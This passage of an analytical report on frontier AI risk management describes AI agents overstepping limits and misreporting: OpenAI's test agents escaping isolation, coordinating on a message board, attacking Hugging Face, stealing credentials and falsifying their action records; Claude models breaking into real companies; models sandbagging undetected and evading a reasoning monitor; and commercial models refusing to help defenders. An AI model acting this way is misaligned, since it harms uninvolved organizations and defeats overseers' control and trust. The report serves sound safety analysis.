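| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model behavior |
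| November 2026 | OpenAI | Describes new safety reviews at each stage | Safeguards |

Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not established that the model could. About a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it. The reasoning is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

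A similar loss of confidence followed over whether models could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating that work, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model despite that determination.

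A company that becomes less confident that a model is below a risk threshold should factor that into its decisions, even if it hasn't discovered a danger. Suppose its estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold rises from 2 to 30 percent. If only a model above the threshold is dangerous, the company's estimate of the risk rises 15-fold, even if the model later turns out to be below the threshold.

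On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. By September 1, it had much better evidence of that ability, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's defenses and ran commands on the computer. It also scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about.

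Astra's hacking ability had clearly risen, but whether the risk also rose depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a nearly fivefold drop. If each successful request were five times as dangerous with Astra, the total risk from those requests would be slightly higher than with Sol.

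Monitoring a model's chain of thought also became a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, and judged the safeguards sufficient. The company released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the company's first warning.

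The basis for OpenAI's reassurance had also changed. In April 2025, it said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. In September 2026, it said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. If a safeguard had failed in 2025, the model's limited abilities would still have provided protection. By OpenAI's account, that protection no longer exists for hacking, so the same failure would now be more dangerous.

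OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls and delayed parts of the model's development. It was also rewriting the framework that contained the rule for Critical models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### When the threshold itself moves

Redefined thresholds are the hardest entries in this series to interpret, because a developer can change a threshold either because it has learned more or because the old one was inconvenient. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated an AI's ability to survive and copy itself without help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level originally set, didn't require those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. The change could be justified, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is.

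Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. In March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to speed up progress dramatically. In February 2026, two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out automated research, it replaced the whole policy. The current threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. A separate threshold now covers the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic still has to assess.

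In July, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI would not be enough to meet the second condition if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, if other sources of progress declined enough to halve the rate, but AI doubled it again, the measured rate would stay the same. The condition would not be met, even though half of the progress would now depend on AI. This makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, which is Anthropic's aim for the threshold, but it would miss a gradual rise in dependence on AI.

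Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says that an original goal was to make companies work urgently on protections. Companies have less reason for urgency if they can revise a threshold as a model approaches it.

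OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that regulators can bring back a risk threshold that a developer has dropped. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, describes how OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it didn't fit a framework about specified severe harms. OpenAI then included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The list of risks OpenAI reported on had changed with the law, and Maynard finds little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown in between.

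### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these behaviors.

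Jain also said that OpenAI wanted a model that wouldn't give up when a task became difficult, but that greater persistence can make a model more likely to exceed its permissions. A gain in usefulness could therefore reduce safety even if the model learned no new dangerous skill, and tests for hacking or biological knowledge would not detect this.

The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Comparing a model with the previous one is a good way to catch a sudden decline, but it could miss a slow one. If each release misreported its actions 5 percent more often than the last, the rate would double in about 14 releases. OpenAI would also need a fixed standard to prevent this, and outsiders can't tell from Jain's remark how its bar works. The company canceled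 the release but hopes to train later models from the same base model.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day the cancellation became public. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models can develop unexpected properties at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for their safety as rigorously as in aviation.

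OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review at each stage by November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave.

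Safety cases put the burden of proof on the company. Under a simple capability threshold, a company can proceed with a model until a test shows that it has crossed the threshold, so a missing test has the same effect as a passed one. A safety case has to include positive evidence of safety, so a missing test leaves a gap in the argument. But outsiders find it harder to check an argument than a list of required controls. Anthropic, which has also moved toward this approach, concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes an argument good enough. It recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

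### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Companies can also defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the existing danger. This is sometimes plainly right. A model that repeats instructions from a public textbook gives an attacker almost nothing new, and blocking it would inconvenience biology students for little benefit.

Anthropic uses a broader version of the argument, in which the existing danger includes other companies' AI. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Under its current policy, if Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals'. If the argument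 is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

The trouble with marginal risk is that today's addition becomes part of tomorrow's baseline. Suppose a regulator lets each new model carry up to 10 percent more risk than the riskiest one already available. After 24 releases, the permitted risk is

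$$1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$$

times the original, although no release broke the rule. One company that released a model every three months would take six years to get there. Six companies that each did so, and took turns to set the new baseline, would need only one.

A fixed baseline keeps a risk threshold from shifting as AI models improve. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Karnofsky quotes two earlier thresholds with looser wording. Anthropic's first policy measured risk against "today's baseline", which could mean the date of the policy or the date of a model's test. Google DeepMind's original threshold for biology compared a model's help with "other means". If those include rival AI systems, the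 baseline rises whenever a rival releases a better model.

Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. To measure uplift over 2021 tools, researchers would need people who work with only those tools, and METR has already had trouble finding programmers willing to give up AI. Companies may have to estimate the old baseline from past experiments, but even with a rough estimate they could detect a tenfold increase that they would miss in a series of small comparisons.

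### Whether one more reckless developer matters

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a justification for endangering everyone. If a laboratory's poor security created a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. Krueger also points out that a company can satisfy a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A company barred from releasing a model with 30 percent more risk could release three models in a row with about 9 percent more each. He also argues that one company's share of the total risk can't be very small, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

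A reply to Krueger disputes this last point with an example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build it determines the outcome. The probability that at least one builds it is $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3 percent. With two developers it is 86.4 percent. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, far below a third of the total.

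The arithmetic is right, but it supports Krueger's larger complaint. Because the three developers are identical, each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points. These contributions add up to 8.6 points, while the total risk is 89.3 percent. They leave out almost all of the risk because any two developers would be enough to cause most of it. If all three stopped, the risk in this example would fall to zero.

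The third developer's contribution also looks small only because the other two are so dangerous. If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97 percent with three developers and 1.99 percent with two. The third would account for nearly a third of the total, in line with Krueger's simple estimate. He accepts that the estimate works better when risks are small, and that it can also be wrong when developers share the same technology and so tend to fail together.

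A developer might still reduce the risk by taking part if it is safer than its rivals. In the example with three developers, suppose the third has a 50 percent chance of making its AI safe and an equal chance of finishing first. Its participation then lowers the total risk from 86.4 percent to 76 percent. To avoid raising the risk, it needs only about a 19 percent chance of making its AI safe, against 10 percent for the others. This is the strongest argument for joining a dangerous race, but every developer has reason to believe that it is the careful one, and the risk would still be enormous.

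Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a company that can't influence anyone else, but a poor standard for a regulator, who can require all the companies to act together. Anthropic's policy makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do, which only partly addresses the problem.

### Risk spread across many models

Under a framework that assesses models one at a time, every model can pass while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If six companies each have five such models in use and the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 3 percent a year. The UK's nuclear limits also apply to each plant, but countries add nuclear plants slowly and governments know how many there are. AI companies can release several models in a month, and users can run many copies of each.

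Slow harms may not count toward the total. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if the harm is measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh's scenario starts with many smaller losses that society could repair one by one, so most of them would fail these tests. Maynard argues more generally that companies' own frameworks favor risks that are severe, easy to measure and audit, and possible to address with little competitive disadvantage.

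Anthropic's Risk Reports take a somewhat broader view. They cover all of the company's publicly released models and some internal ones, include an overall risk assessment, and appear every three to six months. Comparing successive reports could reveal a rise in risk that wasn't obvious from any single release, if Anthropic keeps its definitions stable. But Anthropic can't see most of what happens with its rivals' models. An attacker could get half of a plan from one company's model and the rest from another's without either company noticing anything alarming.

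To detect this kind of accumulation, a regulator would need compatible reports from every major developer, including how many people and agents use each model, how often safeguards fail, and which incidents involve more than one company's systems. It could then set a limit on the industry's total risk, measured against a fixed baseline, and divide it among the developers. Each new company or model would have to fit within that limit, so a developer could no longer justify its own risk by citing the risk from others.

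## Accidents and near misses

A risk limit works only if companies keep to it in their daily work, and organizations often drift away from such limits without deciding to. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers keep cutting costs to keep the organization solvent, and staff keep looking for easier ways to do their work. Both pressures push everyday practice toward the point where accidents happen. The pressure toward safety is less constant, because people notice costs and workload every day but rarely know how close they are to an accident.

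Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100, so that all three fail together 1 time in a million. If staff let two of them lapse, the chance of having no working safeguard when one is needed rises 10,000-fold, to 1 in 100. Usually nothing happens, because the remaining safeguard still works 99 times out of 100.

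One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for a warning light, but managers turned them down.

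### Seal damage on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded the seal was still safe, and approved more flights. When further damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In January 1986, a seal failed on a cold morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

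Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter discipline would not have saved the crew. They had come to treat safe returns as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, hot gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the design allowed no burning, so any burning meant something was wrong.

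The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay because of the cold. It was 36°F when the shuttle took off. The discussion that night focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that seals in the main joints had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F, but on only 3 of the 19 warmer ones.

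### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

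According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the trouble began in May. Agents in training could download approved software from a shared internal server. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found the note and left their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

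On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but staff didn't discover this until July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again within about a day.

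This sequence resembles the shuttle's in some ways. Staff investigated each problem, fixed or tolerated it, and work continued. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But NASA's managers had discussed the seal damage for years and formally accepted it, whereas OpenAI's leaders for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Vaughan described how important details got lost at NASA too, as reports moved up the organization.

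The comparison is also flawed because AI systems learn, whereas damage to one seal doesn't make the next more likely to burn. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to exploit the agents' surroundings had become more common as it trained the main model in the attack, partly because they sometimes earned rewards. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier one was in use. An anomaly that a company tolerates in training can therefore become regular behavior in the finished model.

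Agents also look for gaps, and can use what they gain at one barrier to attack the next. The barriers' failures are then no longer independent, so if three barriers each fail 1 percent of the time, the chance that all three fail may be much higher than one in a million. The drift at OpenAI was also far quicker than at NASA, where seal damage recurred for more than four years before the accident. A yearly safety review would have missed the whole episode at OpenAI. But a company can change its software in days, rather than the years it takes to redesign a rocket.

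### What happened at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of other AI agents, which they considered unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior up to July 13, so it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

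Impossible tasks seem to have started the cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the cheat would have worked right away.

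In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but many joined to help the group, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions, though METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique.

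The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, stole passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data. They also broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator access, and took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers.

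Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on July 13, after its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. The company may also have been lucky, because many of the agents' runs had ended at the same time early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity in its own network until July 19, and realized the next day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

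Safeguards also hindered the defenders. Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

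Agents at OpenAI could reach the internet by breaking into one shared server, because there was no second, independent barrier. OpenAI had no automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning during these tests and no clear procedure for deciding when agents' misbehavior should stop a test. It has since added this monitoring, and estimates that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that agents can become over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Both estimates come from OpenAI's own tests, which it designed after it knew what had gone wrong.

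### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations during hacking tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth among transcripts that its first search had missed. In all four cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The outside company that built the tests had left internet access open, and neither it nor Anthropic had noticed.

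| Model | What it did | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorized access | Anthropic discovered it months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Took passwords and user data, and deleted records | Anthropic discovered it in July |
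| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The library's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

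Reliable isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, nobody watched the tests live, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations described in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had changed its view after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and editing what the model saw. The model behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and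 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The first account of a near miss may therefore be too reassuring, particularly when it relies on a model's own explanation.

The same bias could weaken monitoring. Anthropic tested whether its new safeguards would have caught the incidents. The live blocking monitors reliably caught them, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

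### Rehearsal, negligence or a test flight

In 2019, Paul Christiano described slow and sudden ways of losing control of AI. In November 2026, he gave a series of lectures on the risk of an AI takeover, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, where he is a board member. The host Rob Wiblin summarizes Christiano's view of the Hugging Face attack as "almost the same arc" that a takeover attempt would follow. Agents opened a forbidden channel, organized, broke out of their test, and eventually took control of the computers running it. The main differences from a takeover attempt were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and lacked the ambition to take over completely.

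These are large omissions. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and they left so much evidence that investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. But before July, it was reasonable to hope that hundreds of agents would struggle to find one another, divide up the work and break into a well-defended company. The attack shows that these difficulties no longer offer much protection against a future group that does want to keep its access.

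AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that expects AI to change society much as earlier technologies did, blames OpenAI for failing to use known controls that would have prevented the incident. It also treats the incident as support for its hypothesis that dangerous abilities develop continuously and become visible before they can do serious harm. The agents' misbehavior drew wide publicity and a fierce public reaction while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks.

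OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have caught the attack supports this reading. However, the controls existed before the attack, and OpenAI didn't use them. The newsletter acknowledges that it had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Rasmussen's model suggests that companies neglect them because isolation and monitoring take time and money every day, while their absence usually has no visible effect.

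The Breakthrough Journal, which describes itself as a longtime supporter of technological progress, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own will. In its view, they were given impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards deliberately turned off, and used tactics that training had rewarded. It compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. It also considers misuse by people a far more obvious danger than agents acting against their developers' wishes.

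Both companies had removed protections their customers have, as the magazine says. But test pilots avoid populated areas, and these tests damaged organizations that had never agreed to take part. The distinction between test models and commercial ones is also less clear than the comparison suggests, since about 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Even if commercial safeguards make such behavior 100 times rarer, growth in the number of agents could cancel much of that gain.

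Paul Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. He told BetaKit (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*) that the incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms" but that similar behavior in much more powerful systems could be irreversible. If he is right, later incidents should involve agents that hide from people as well as graders, and that try to keep their access after a test ends.

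AI as Normal Technology is cautiously optimistic that controls can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest in them. It treats companies' response as a test of its framework, under which break-ins should become rarer at companies that adopt good controls, even as their models improve. The Breakthrough Journal's argument implies that agents with ordinary commercial safeguards will rarely do anything similar, and that most serious harm will come from people deliberately misusing AI. A large, unrequested break-in by a properly safeguarded commercial agent would be strong evidence against both of these more reassuring readings.

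### The weakened cryptography

The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 are a different kind of case because no agent had to escape or attack anyone. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record. The agency agreed with the companies that there is no immediate threat to the public.

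The algorithms are as strong as they were before, but people had overestimated their strength. The weaknesses were there from the start, like the design error in the I-35W bridge, but their discovery makes them more dangerous. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, others with similar models may well do so too, and keeping the methods secret will protect people only for a limited time.

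Replacements already exist because governments and researchers have spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography. In 2024, the United States published its first standards designed to resist them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their discoveries don't affect these standards, so preparing for quantum computers gave the world extra margin against this danger too. Both companies plan to finish switching to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

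Whether the switch comes soon enough can be expressed in years, using a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. If information must stay secret for $x$ years, switching takes $y$ years, and attackers will be able to break the old algorithm in $z$ years, some secrets are in danger whenever

$$x + y > z.$$

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it later. If a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs 3 years to switch to a new algorithm, the old one has to hold for 23 years. AI progress can suddenly shorten the time the old algorithm will hold, but the time needed to switch depends on how quickly thousands of organizations replace their software. Those organizations also can't tell how much time they have lost while the details remain secret. Few other defenses have a tested replacement ready. If AI made it much easier to design a dangerous virus, for example,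 we couldn't replace people's immune systems as we replace software.

### What a near miss can show

In every near miss, some protection fails and something else prevents the worst outcome. The near miss is evidence that a defense works if a reliable barrier prevented that outcome, but evidence of a thin safety margin if luck did.

The accident at Three Mile Island followed a similar near miss at another nuclear plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They recognized the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at 9 percent power, was unharmed. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running near full power. Nobody had warned the operators there about the earlier event. They took more than two hours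 to close off the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each serious event was to damage a reactor core, given what had failed and what protection remained. It calls an event a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities gives a rough estimate of the cumulative hazard even when no disaster has occurred. For example, three AI near misses with a 1 percent, 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent chance of becoming catastrophes would add 0.016 to the estimate.

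Nuclear engineers can base these estimates on decades of data about valves and pumps. AI developers have much less data, but unlike NASA, they can replay an incident many times. Anthropic did this with the research model that stopped its own attack. When it re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident, the model usually continued attacking, so its original decision to stop, which had looked like a working safeguard, was probably luck.

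Developers can also test new models in a simulation of a past incident. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. That suggests improvement, but before doing harm, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take such an action against a real company.

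Yearly incident totals don't show whether safety margins are thin or defenses are working. Investigators also need to know how often agents had a chance to cause harm and didn't, just as data from the undamaged shuttle flights would have shown the danger of cold. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it came across a vulnerable real system. If it had come across one in only 60 runs, it would have attacked in 10 percent of them.

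Records should also show which barrier stopped each incident and how often that barrier has been tested. If a final safeguard has stopped all 10 attacks that reached it, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The records must also be kept where the agents can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The public learns about many of them late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before it became public.

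Even when a company promptly discloses a near miss, it can remain unclear what prevented the harm. On November 18, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The case is mildly reassuring if a safeguard blocked the scripts, but if the agent just happened not to run them, the next agent might. OpenAI could estimate how often that would happen by replaying the incident a few hundred times.

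## Expert forecasts of catastrophic risk

Any probability given for a catastrophe that hasn't happened depends on judgment, because nobody can replay the event hundreds of times, as a company can with a near miss. The most useful forecasts for assessing the safety margin are about a particular AI ability. They estimate how much danger the ability adds and how much of that danger safeguards could remove.

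### Biological risk if AI reaches a threshold

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting world politics. Both groups estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

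The experts also thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent, but this fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By this estimate, the two measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the experts may have assumed better protection than companies can provide.

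Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' estimate for 2028 should then have risen fivefold.

The institute's next survey found no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to estimate the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. Before the results of the laboratory trial in Cambridge were known, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. After they learned that AI had made no detectable difference to the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

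The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that forecasters gave the virology test less weight once AI had passed it. The experts had probably given it too much weight earlier, since the novices had models from the same period and still mostly failed in the laboratory.

A laboratory result would be a better trigger for a forecast. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent, and to 1.3 percent if half of the people with AI succeeded.

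Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Expertise in virology didn't help people predict the trial. The median virologist expected 40 percent of the AI group to succeed and the median superforecaster expected 16 percent, but only 5 percent did.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate the risk. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who finds that number too high can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a bare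 guess.

### Yearly, ten-year and conditional risks

Yearly risks compound as monthly ones do, so a risk of 1.5 percent a year becomes 14 percent over ten years. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10 percent risk over a decade averages just over 1 percent a year.

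A conditional risk must be combined with the probability of its condition. If $A$ is rapid AI progress and $E$ is a catastrophe, then

$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A).$$

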